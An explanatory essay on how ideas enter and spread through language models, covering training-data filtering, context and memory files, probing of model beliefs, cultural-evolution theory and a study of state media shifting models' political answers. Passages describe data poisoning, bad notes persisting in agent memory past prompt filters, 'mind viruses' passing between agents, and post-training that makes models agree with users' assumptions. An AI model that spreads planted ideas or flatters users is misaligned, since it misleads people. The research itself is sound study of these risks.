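# How persuasive ideas spread into and through language models

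## How ideas can enter and leave a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training and a conversational interface. Language models learn from text that people have published, and people now read, quote and republish what the models produce, so an idea can enter a model and leave it again. Cultural evolution, the study of why some beliefs spread and last, has mostly dealt with beliefs held by people. In a language model system, how long an idea lasts depends first on whether it is stored in the numbers set by training, in the text of one conversation, or in a file on a disk.

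### What the model computes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, illustrates this with the opening "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and less to thousands of other tokens. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers.

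The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, often billions of them, are multipliers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are intermediate results that the model computes afresh for each text as the text passes through its layers. A claim that the model picked up in training exists as small shifts across many weights that make some continuations more likely than others, so there is no list of facts that an engineer could open and correct.

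### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more likely next time. This happens trillions of times, and no step checks whether the text is true.

Most companies disclose little about what their models learn from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole training run at the Allen Institute for AI, including how web pages were selected. The pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. The team began with 252.6 billion archived documents. Filters for spam, repetitive pages and non-English text removed 84.6% of them. Two thirds of the remainder were exact copies of other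 documents. Removing these, along with near-copies and repeated passages, left about 9.7 billion documents. A classifier then scored each page for quality. In the team's worked example, the mix drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times.

These choices affect which ideas enter the model. Putting the same article on a thousand websites should gain its author very little, since the filters keep one copy. A thousand differently worded articles with the same message would probably all be kept, and a page that the classifier rates as well written may be included several times.

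A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by training it on example answers and then by rewarding better ones. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about nine days, compared with about 47 for everything before it. Because post-training adjusts the same weights, it can change which previously learned ideas the model expresses. It also introduces new tendencies. Barolo notes that rewarding answers people like makes a model more likely to agree with the user's assumptions.

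Training data has a cutoff date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, learned from text up to the end of September 2024. Anything newer than a model's cutoff has to reach it in another way.

### Context, retrieval and memory files

The other way is through the context, which is all the text available to a model when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, files and retrieved pages. Every token in the context can influence the next prediction, but none of them changes the weights. The context has a maximum size, which is 400,000 tokens for GPT-5, and it does not persist after the conversation ends.

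Retrieval means looking up documents, often by web search, and placing them in the context before the model answers. Commonly, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and what to look for. Ordinary software runs the search and pastes the result into the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that repeats this cycle over many steps, using tools, files and messages, until it finishes a task.

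Developers give agents files so that information can carry over from one session to the next. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes two kinds. People write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes notes for itself based on the corrections and preferences it encounters. Each session starts with a fresh context, and the software loads both into it. The documentation says they are treated as context, not enforced rules, and that reliably blocking an action requires a separate mechanism. A larger context window would not replace these files because, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, it lets the model work with more information at one time but stores nothing between sessions.

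*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, explains that a designer can limit safety checks to the current instructions and tool calls only if the agent resets after every task. Once notes carry over in files, a bad note from an ordinary exchange can take effect long after that exchange has ended, and filtering the current prompt does not prevent this.

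### One claim, followed along each route

Suppose a local website reports that Tennick Bridge, an invented bridge, is unsafe.

The report may enter training data if a crawler copies the page and the page gets through the filters. Pretraining then makes "unsafe" a slightly more likely word in sentences about Tennick Bridge. A central question in research on data poisoning (placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves) is how many pages it takes to make a real difference. A claim that has entered the weights can last as long as anyone uses them, even if engineers repair the bridge and the website corrects its report, because neither changes the weights. The developer can train the model further or withdraw it, but if it has published the weights for download, old copies will keep running on other people's machines.

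A user can also type the claim into a chat. The model then has it in context and may plan a detour or draft a letter to the council based on it. Someone else who asks the same model about the bridge a minute later gets an answer unaffected by that chat. The claim lasts for one conversation, unless the software saves a note of it or the developer later trains on the transcript.

If the user asks about the bridge and the model runs a search, the search adds the website's report to the context, though the user didn't type it and may never have seen it. The report lasts no longer in that conversation than a typed claim would. But the page is still online, and the next person's search may fetch it again, so it can keep influencing answers for as long as it stays up and the search engine ranks it well. If the page is corrected, the next answer that draws on it can change too.

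One agent may send another a message saying that the bridge is unsafe, and the second writes this into its memory file. The second agent's context then disappears, but the software reloads the file at the next session, and the agent may repeat the warning to a third. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) recreated this route in an experiment in *Mind Viruses*. In one of their set-ups, agents meet briefly, exchange messages and lose their context between sessions, so an idea reaches the next meeting only if it gets into a file. It then lasts as long as somebody keeps the file. A shared file can spread the idea further. If a team keeps its CLAUDE.md with the project's code, the same sentence is loaded into every member's sessions. Ding and colleagues describe how even a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the retrieval software ranks it higher.

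Technical controls on a model don't extend to the people who read its answers. A claim that a bridge is unsafe may be in the model's context for only thirty seconds, but someone who reads it in an answer may avoid the bridge for years and tell the neighbours.

Finally, the reader may post the answer online, where a crawler can collect it for the next training set. A claim that began in one short-lived context can then end up in the weights of a later model and last as long as those weights are in use. This takes many months. Olmo 3, for example, came out late in 2025 and was trained on web pages from before the end of 2024. Other model-written text goes into the training data directly. More than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's short second stage of training were synthetic, including reasoning written by other models such as Gemini. The quality classifier for web pages may also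 favor machine text, because its examples of good writing included WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Has a model that calls the bridge unsafe come to believe it? One school of philosophers ties belief to prediction: a system believes something if assuming so lets an observer predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, forecasting social science experiments) and asked 16 differently worded questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Then they checked whether one number per case, *z*, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

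logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*), with *b* above zero,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *a* and *b* are constants for that question. In words, a stronger belief always makes the matching decision likelier. For the most capable models the fit was good. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, a belief inferred from some answers predicted the others at 0.8 to 0.95. Weak models did much worse.

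*Are language models rational? (2024)* sets out a serious objection to calling this belief. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, while a language model's internal states are judged only by how well they help predict text. On this view, a state that reproduces a common falsehood is working correctly. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose testing a model's internal states for accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and whether the model uses them in producing its output. For tracing how ideas spread, the predictive sense of belief is enough. It covers whether the claim about the bridge changes what the model does, and leaves open whether believing involves anything more.

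Researchers measure a model's belief in three ways. They can ask the model, which gives its stated belief. They can look at the probabilities it gives to rival answers, "safe" and "unsafe", just before the software picks one. Or they can record the model's activations on many statements they know to be true or false, fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two, and apply it to the statement about the bridge.

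The results can differ widely. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had a very small model judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. It answered YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. Yet the gap between its scores for YES and NO was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this gap scored 0.89 on the same scale, and a probe reached 0.96. The model favoured YES so heavily that even the conclusions with the smallest gap got a YES, so the differences between them never showed in its answers. Adjusting the threshold for answering YES, a single number, raised the score to 81%.

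A gap between a model's answer and a probe's reading need not mean that the model conceals what it knows. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes often outperform a model's answers merely because they are better calibrated on uncertain ones. Probes can also mislead. When models wrote free answers, Villuri and colleagues matched published probing results using ten visible features of the answer text, without using the activations.

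Some disagreements do come from what a model has learned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to questions in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions it still gave the right answers higher probability. Training had changed its written answers far more than its multiple-choice probabilities. The more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could tell them from the truth.

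Asking capable models what they believe works better than these cases suggest. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, one stated probability from the best models had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But the same model can hold different beliefs in different conversations. When the models reasoned at length before answering, about half the variation in their stated probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce. Beliefs that come from the weights therefore need to be tested separately from those formed within one context.

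### Repeating, adopting and passing on

A model that summarises the website's report will repeat the claim that Tennick Bridge is unsafe, which shows little about whether the model believes it. The model has adopted the claim if it affects other answers, for instance if the model plans a cycling route that avoids the bridge without being asked to. It passes the claim on when it presents it to a new reader or another agent.

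A model can pass on an idea without adopting it, as when it summarizes a claim for a reader. Papadopoulos and colleagues point to earlier attacks in which shared storage copied a message word for word without persuading any agent. A model can also adopt an idea and never mention it. Papadopoulos and colleagues study mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that lead an agent that adopts them to pass them to other agents, so they needed to measure adoption. They had a second model score each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and counted the idea as adopted only if the file scored 3, meaning that it clearly argued for the idea. Questioning the agents afterwards had proved too noisy. A memory file is still only indirect evidence of adoption, and the measure can miss cases. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to memory in one of the tests, apparently because it lacked skill with the task, so its low score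 there is poor evidence that it hadn't adopted the idea.

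## Theories of why ideas spread and persist

Researchers in cultural evolution use the word "culture" broadly. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), the main attempt to apply the field to AI, defines it as information that individuals acquire from one another and that can affect what they do. This definition includes both a rumour about a bridge and a religion.

Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists developed the field's theories to explain human culture. They have long disagreed about how ideas pass from one person to another. One view is that people copy ideas, and copy some more than others. The other is that people rebuild an idea each time they adopt it, and that the changes they make largely explain which ideas survive.

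### Memes

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots, that passes from brain to brain by imitation. He argued that evolution needs replicators, things that exist in many copies and give rise to more, and that genes are one kind and memes another. One of his illustrations is the song of the saddleback, a New Zealand bird. The males on one island had about nine songs between them, which they learned from neighbours rather than from their fathers. Occasionally a bird miscopied a song, and other birds learned the new version accurately and kept it going for years.

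Dawkins listed three qualities of a successful replicator: how long a copy lasts, how many copies it produces, and how accurate they are. He thought the lifespan of any single copy hardly matters and the number of copies matters far more. His own memory of "Auld Lang Syne" would end with his life, and his printed songbook would not last much longer, but he expected the tune to last for centuries because people keep making new copies. Rapid copying may not last, as with pop songs and stiletto heels. But Jewish religious law has lasted for thousands of years, which he attributed mostly to written records.

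An idea can spread this way without being true or benefiting the people who hold it. Dawkins explained belief in a god by its psychological appeal, since it offers answers to troubling questions and promises that injustice will be put right. Some of his colleagues objected that this doesn't explain why the belief appeals to people. Most later theories are attempts to explain that appeal more fully.

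Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied. Scientists change an idea when they pass it on, as he had done in *The Selfish Gene* with the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers. He answered that the meme is only the part of an idea shared by everyone who understands it. Two biologists, for example, can both accept Darwin's theory without sharing a sentence of his wording. But this answer weakens the concept of the meme, because nobody can say in advance which part of an idea will be shared.

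### Biased transmission

A theory of culture can also track how common a belief is from one generation to the next, without relying on exact units. Boyd and Richerson (1985) took this approach in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, and their terms for transmission biases are still standard in the field. A transmission bias is a tendency to notice, keep or pass on some ideas more than others. The bias is direct if it depends on the idea itself, as when an alarming rumour is easier to remember than a dull one. It is indirect if it depends on the source, as when people copy a successful person's opinions as well as their working habits. It is frequency-dependent if it depends on how many others hold the idea. Boyd and Richerson also described guided variation, in which people adjust what they have learned based on their own experience and pass on the adjusted version.

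Conformity is the best-known frequency-dependent bias, and it has a precise meaning here. Suppose a fraction *p* of a population holds idea A and the rest hold B. A newcomer meets three people at random and adopts one of the two ideas. If all three agree, the newcomer agrees with them. If two of the three hold A, someone who copied one of them at random would adopt A two thirds of the time. A conformist does so more often, with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, as *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* sets out. *D* runs from 0, for no conformity, to 1, for always following the majority. Weighting each possible trio by how often it occurs gives the share holding A in the next generation:

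*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)(2/3 + *D*/3) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²(1/3 − *D*/3)

which simplifies to Boyd and Richerson's rule:

*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The last bracket is positive when A is in the majority and negative when it is in the minority, so conformity makes the more common idea even more common. If 70% hold A and *D* is 1, the share rises to 78% in the next generation, then to 88% and 96%. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out that even weak conformity eventually spreads the initial majority's idea to everyone. Copying one person at random would leave the share at 70%, apart from chance variation. The theory therefore counts learners as conformists only if they copy the majority *disproportionately*, which here means adopting its view more than 70% of the time.

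The rule has a known weakness when a group is almost evenly split. People can be good at spotting a narrow majority, but *Conformity in mate choice* notes that the formula cannot reproduce such a sharp response because it assumes each learner sees only three others.

A majority might keep growing because its idea is more appealing, so growth alone is not evidence of conformity. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* makes this point in its title, and it applies equally to a group of AI agents that end up agreeing.

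### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised the main objection to memes, and in 1996 he set out an alternative. He argued that people mostly reconstruct ideas rather than copy them. Someone who retells a joke usually remembers the point, not the exact words, and makes up the rest from what they already know about jokes, people and the world. They treat the version they heard as a set of clues and rebuild most of the joke themselves. If the two versions match, this may be because the tellers think alike rather than because one copied the other accurately.

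Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, describe a split between two schools. The Californian school, which follows Boyd and Richerson, gives the main role to selection among ideas, while the Parisian school, which follows Sperber, gives it to the changes people make when they pass ideas on. These changes tend to move an idea towards certain forms, which the Parisian school calls cultural attractors.

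Suppose an inspector reports hairline cracks in two of a bridge's fourteen bearings. One person tells a friend that the bridge has cracks, another says it is badly built, and after several retellings most people say it is about to fall down. Many of them may have arrived at that version separately rather than copying it from a single original. This pattern is called an attractor, whatever its cause. Here the cause might be that people remember dangers better than numbers.

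Even weak preferences can shape which ideas spread if most people share them. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review experiments in which large groups had to invent names and categories for unfamiliar things. Individuals preferred very different categories, yet separate large groups ended up with similar systems. Slight preferences that most people shared were enough to predict those systems.

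Followers of Boyd and Richerson accept that people copy ideas badly, but deny that this rules out selection. Henrich and Boyd (2002) built a model showing that a population can replicate ideas accurately even when individuals replicate them very inaccurately. For example, suppose everyone holds A, and one time in ten a learner mishears A as B or B as A. If each learner listens to one person, the share holding A drops to about 55% within ten generations, close to an even split. If each learner instead listens to three people and adopts the version most of them seem to hold, the share settles at about 94%. Learners still mishear each person one time in ten, but they rarely mishear two of the three at once.

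This answers the complaint that copying is inaccurate. It is a weaker answer to Sperber's claim that the changes tend in a particular direction, because a majority of three doesn't help if all three have made the same mistake. How much selection matters compared with rewriting therefore depends on the case, and both can be measured.

### Separating selection from rewriting

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, does this. Give every message in a collection a score *z* for some trait, such as how alarming it is, and let *w* be the number of copies that people make of it. Let Δ*z* be the average difference in score between a message and its copies. With a bar for an average over the original messages and E for the same thing, the average score of the copies is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives

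Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive if messages with higher scores tend to have more copies. The first term measures the effect of people copying some messages more than others, and the second measures the effect of messages changing when people copy them.

Suppose half the messages are neutral (*z* = 0) and people copy each one once. The other half are alarming (*z* = 1) and people copy each one three times, but tone it down so that every copy scores 0.4 lower. The average number of copies is 2. The covariance between *z* and the number of copies is 0.5 × 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives a selection effect of +0.25. The rewriting effect is 0.5 × 3 × (−0.4) / 2 = −0.30. The average *z* therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.45, although people copied the alarming messages three times as often. A direct count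 gives the same average, because there are three copies at 0.6 for every neutral copy, and 1.8 / 4 = 0.45.

Someone who looked only at which messages people shared would have predicted the opposite. The two effects would have cancelled out if each copy had lost a third of a point.

The selection and rewriting effects also change differently over time. Suppose the toned-down messages are still copied three times each and lose another 0.4. This group now makes up three quarters of all messages, leaving fewer neutral ones to outnumber, so the selection effect drops to +0.09. The rewriting effect grows to −0.36. Selection depends on differences between messages and tends to reduce them, whereas steady rewriting in one direction can continue until the text reaches a form that people no longer change.

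The equation holds for any set of numbers, so it cannot explain why people share alarming messages or tone them down. It can predict the next round only if the same habits continue. But both schools can measure its two terms. The Californian school expects the first term to be larger in most cases that matter, and the Parisian school expects the second to be larger.

### Why a chain of learners returns to its starting assumptions

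*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves, for one idealised case, where rewriting that has a direction ends. It studies iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before. The paper is about how languages change, but the mathematics applies to any belief.

Their learners follow Bayes' rule. They all start with the same prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing some data, a learner works out the posterior, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. It picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and uses it to produce new data, which are the only data the next learner sees.

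Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with 0.2, and each learner sees one piece of data that points to the previous learner's hypothesis 90% of the time. The chain starts with someone who holds B. Nine times out of ten the next learner sees data pointing to B. Its posterior for A is then

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

One time in ten, the data misleadingly point to A, and the posterior for A is then 0.97. The chance that the first learner adopts A is therefore 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.37. It rises to 0.57 for the second learner and 0.77 for the fifth, and settles at 0.8, the prior probability of A. In a chain that starts from A, the chance falls to the same value.

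The original evidence enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every step, so after enough steps no trace of the starting point is left. Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds for any set of hypotheses and any amount of data per learner, as long as the chain can move from any hypothesis to any other.

Better data slow the process but don't change its outcome. The table gives the chance that a learner holds A in a chain that started from B.

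| How the learners choose | Data accuracy | After 1 learner | After 2 | After 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, according to the posterior | 90% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| At random, according to the posterior | 99% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Always the likeliest hypothesis | 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the way learners choose. If they always take the most likely hypothesis, one piece of data that is right 90% of the time is enough to outweigh a prior of 0.8 for A. Every learner then adopts the hypothesis its data favors, errors are equally likely in both directions, and the probability of A ends at 0.5. With a prior of 0.95, the data would never outweigh the prior, so every learner would choose A from the first step on. Depending on the numbers, the result can show no trace of the prior or greatly exaggerate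 it.

The chain also does not have to end at the prior if learners hear from several people at once or can check what they hear against the world. For example, a false rumour that a bridge has collapsed will not last long among people who drive over it.

Griffiths and Kalish use the word "prior" broadly, for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for a learner to adopt. This includes limits on memory and things learned earlier in other subjects, so a prior need not be inborn. A cultural attractor can then be a hypothesis with a high prior. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) instead defines an attractor as a point where repeated rewriting stops changing a text. Researchers can measure that from the texts alone, without assuming that language models have priors in the way that people do.

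### When an idea grows

Researchers often borrow a simple condition from epidemiology to judge whether an idea that only a few people hold will reach many. The number of carriers grows if the number of contacts each carrier has, multiplied by the chance that a contact becomes a carrier, is above one. It shrinks if the product is below one.

If each carrier of an idea tells 20 people, and 4% of them take it up and pass it on, each carrier produces 0.8 new carriers on average, and 100 carriers dwindle to about 11 after ten rounds. At 6%, each carrier produces 1.2, and 100 carriers grow to about 620. A defence therefore does not have to stop every transmission. Blocking one message in five would lower the average from 1.2 to 0.96, and the idea would slowly die out.

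The chance of transmission has to include the chance that the listener passes the idea on, since someone can be convinced and never mention it. Growth slows as the idea spreads because more contacts already hold it and so don't count as new carriers.

Conformity also holds back rare ideas. When *p* is very small, Boyd and Richerson's rule reduces to roughly *p*′ = (1 − *D*)*p*, so under conformity alone a rare idea always becomes rarer. With *D* at 0.3, an idea that 1% of people hold falls to about 0.7% in the next generation. To spread, it needs some other advantage, such as content that is easy to remember or a source that people trust. Guilbeault and colleagues cite transmission experiments in which a minority version beat the majority one because it fitted better with how people think.

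### Copying, selection and priors in a language model

Applying these theories to language models requires deciding what counts as a copy. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues offer three standards in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*: two texts may have the same tokens in the same order, the same embedding (the list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text) or the same meaning. When they repeatedly fed a model called Mistral its own answers, it kept swapping words such as "essential" and "vital" while repeating the same message. The message was therefore copied almost every time if judged by meaning, but never if judged by tokens.

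For most of the routes ideas take, preserved meaning is a more useful test of whether an idea has spread than identical wording. When software loads an agent's memory file into a new session, the copy is exact, as in Dawkins's account of replicators. When a model summarises a web page, it builds a new text from the old one, which is closer to Sperber's account. In pretraining, word-for-word copying can even be a disadvantage, because filters remove exact duplicates.

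Selection happens in many places, as search engines rank pages, developers filter training data, agents select what to write into their notes, and people decide which answers to post. Dawkins thought of memes as competing for time and attention in human brains. A language model's context is similarly limited, because a search can add only so many pages to it.

Brinkmann and colleagues group these processes by who is choosing. Machines select what people see, as recommendation software does. People select how machines behave, most directly by rating answers during post-training, but also by curating training data and choosing between products. Finally, people and machines compete to do the same work. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that ratings can favour pleasing answers over true ones, which could help believable myths spread. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise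 treats people's preferences as a force that shapes how machines behave.

Machines can add new ideas to human culture as well as choose among old ones. The decisions of professional Go players hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after AlphaGo, a program that had practised largely against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Some of the players' new moves came from neither AlphaGo nor earlier human games. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann (2025) proposes that such discoveries last only under certain conditions, such as people being able to learn them, teach them to others and see that they work. These conditions resemble the biases that Boyd and Richerson described.

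A language model's nearest equivalent to a prior is what it tends to write when its context gives it little to go on. Pretraining and post-training set this tendency in the weights, and the text in the context serves as the data. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem suggests that a text passed through many copies of one model, or through a series of models each trained on the output of the last, will drift towards what the model tends to write anyway. The theorem requires every learner to have the same prior, a condition that copies of one model with the same instructions meet but people never quite do.

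Other assumptions of the theorem are doubtful. Language models sample tokens, which is not the same as sampling a hypothesis from a posterior. Users can also set a model to always choose the most likely token, and the table shows how far the end point can move when learners stop sampling. A new instruction may change what a model favours within a single chain. The theorem is therefore a weak basis for exact predictions about a real model.

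### Where the comparison fails

Developers usually start pretraining a new model from random weights, so an earlier model's ideas reach it only through text. Alternatively, they train an existing model further, and the new model starts with everything the old one had learned. Neither process is much like genetic inheritance, in which offspring receive a mixture of separate genes from two parents and selection can favour one gene over another.

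The market selects whole models rather than individual ideas. Brinkmann and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA model attracted attention because it was small and therefore cheap to run. Anyone who chose it for that reason also got the ideas about history and politics that came with it. An idea can become common this way without anyone preferring it, somewhat like a gene that spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

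Developers also choose the data deliberately. A government that publishes articles in the hope that models will learn from them has a purpose, and so does a developer who removes them. Dawkins stressed that selfish genes and memes have no purposes and that the language of purpose is only a metaphor, so plant breeding may be a better comparison here than natural selection. A developer can also change a filter overnight, after which figures on which ideas got through last year may be a poor guide to the next model. Guilbeault and colleagues argue more broadly that AI gives researchers better tools for measuring culture but is now part of culture and changes it, which makes culture's future course harder to forecast. They also hold that AI systems are better understood as a new cultural technology than as humanlike minds.

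The most serious difference is that every theory in this section assumes a population of separate individuals, but one language model can be in millions of conversations at once. An idea in the weights is present in all of those conversations from the day of release, without having to spread from one to the next. The growth condition does not apply to such an idea, since there are no separate carriers to count. It does apply to an idea that exists only in contexts and memory files, because each agent has to pick it up separately.

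Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other. In the earlier calculation, taking the majority view of three speakers preserved an idea because the speakers made different mistakes. Three agents that run on the same weights are likely to misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is little better evidence than one agent's reading. Brinkmann and colleagues think that a mixture of people and machines with different biases could preserve a wider range of ideas than either would alone, but they fear that market forces will leave a few dominant models and much less of that variety.

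## Political and ideological text absorbed without anyone planting it

A model that learns to predict text also learns which opinions usually come next. Suppose nine in ten Chinese-language web pages about a certain leader praise him, but only four in ten English-language pages do. Pretraining pushes a model towards these proportions, so it will tend to praise the leader far more often in Chinese than in English, even if nobody who wrote the pages was thinking about language models. Post-training may narrow or widen the gap.

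The proportions depend on what crawlers can collect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that state-owned news outlets often have no paywall, while *The New York Times* and other independent publishers are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Censorship adds to the imbalance by removing pages critical of the government before crawlers can copy them.

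### Official phrases in Chinese training data

In a May 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues traced this influence from training text to answers in six studies, five of them about China. They began with two collections of state-coordinated media, which is news that a government has scripted or curated. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and the other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

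In the first study, they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cutoff for a match. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that name political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Pages about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

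Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the official wording. Duplicate filters would probably miss much of it too, because most of the matching documents share only some passages with an official article.

The training data of commercial models are mostly secret, so the second study looked for traces in the models' output. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the right ending. Three GPT models and two Claude models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The researchers estimated that the official phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, even though official language is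 formulaic. The models had therefore probably trained on such text rather than guessed endings they had never seen, though this doesn't show that the text affected the opinions they express.

### Adding the articles to a model

The third study is the only one that changed the training text, so it is the only direct evidence that state-coordinated media causes a lean. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, a downloadable Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate versions on scripted news, unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled outlets, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining.

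After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the smallest number tested, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when questioned in Chinese. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less, so the effect comes partly from Chinese text in general and partly from the scripted news.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. In one case, the answer reversed. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied this and called China a democracy. After training on the same number of ordinary web pages instead, it still called China autocratic.

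The effect also appeared in other languages, including English. It was strongest in those that share many tokens with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

We can't infer from these figures how many articles it would take to shift a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and with little other Chinese text to offset them. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among far more Chinese pages.

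### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. They saw both answers in the same language, so they couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, about chance, for questions unrelated to China.

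With a language model as judge, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. It rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84% for GPT-4o. The fifth study used questions that people typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found a gap in the same direction.

In both studies, the researchers varied the language and kept the question the same, so the results show that language changes the answer but not why. The main rival explanation, which Waight and colleagues discuss themselves, is that Chinese writing may be more favourable to China even when the state has not influenced it. The Llama experiment is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which patriotism alone would not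 explain, although Chinese public opinion might. Uneven post-training across languages could also contribute.

Direct control over a model can produce a much larger lean. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed under Chinese regulation, answered 99% of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did.

### The audit of 37 countries, and newer models

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely its own language was to produce a more favourable answer than English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English answers were slightly more so.

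This result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, public opinion and how much text they put online, and any of these might affect the answers. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which rules out the simple explanation that some languages produce warmer answers about everything.

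Waight and colleagues admit that each of their six studies has other possible explanations on its own, but argue that the influence of state media best fits all six together. That is reasonable for China, where they found the text, showed that it can shift a model and observed the expected gap in commercial models. For the 37 countries in the audit, which do not include China, they observed only the gap. They expect the influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently and uses a language with little other text. A smaller test on vaccination schedules suggests that public health agencies also influence models in a similar way.

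The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on newer models for their project site. Good Authority, a political science site, published the results for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. As in the paper, answers in the local language favoured those in power more in countries with less open media.

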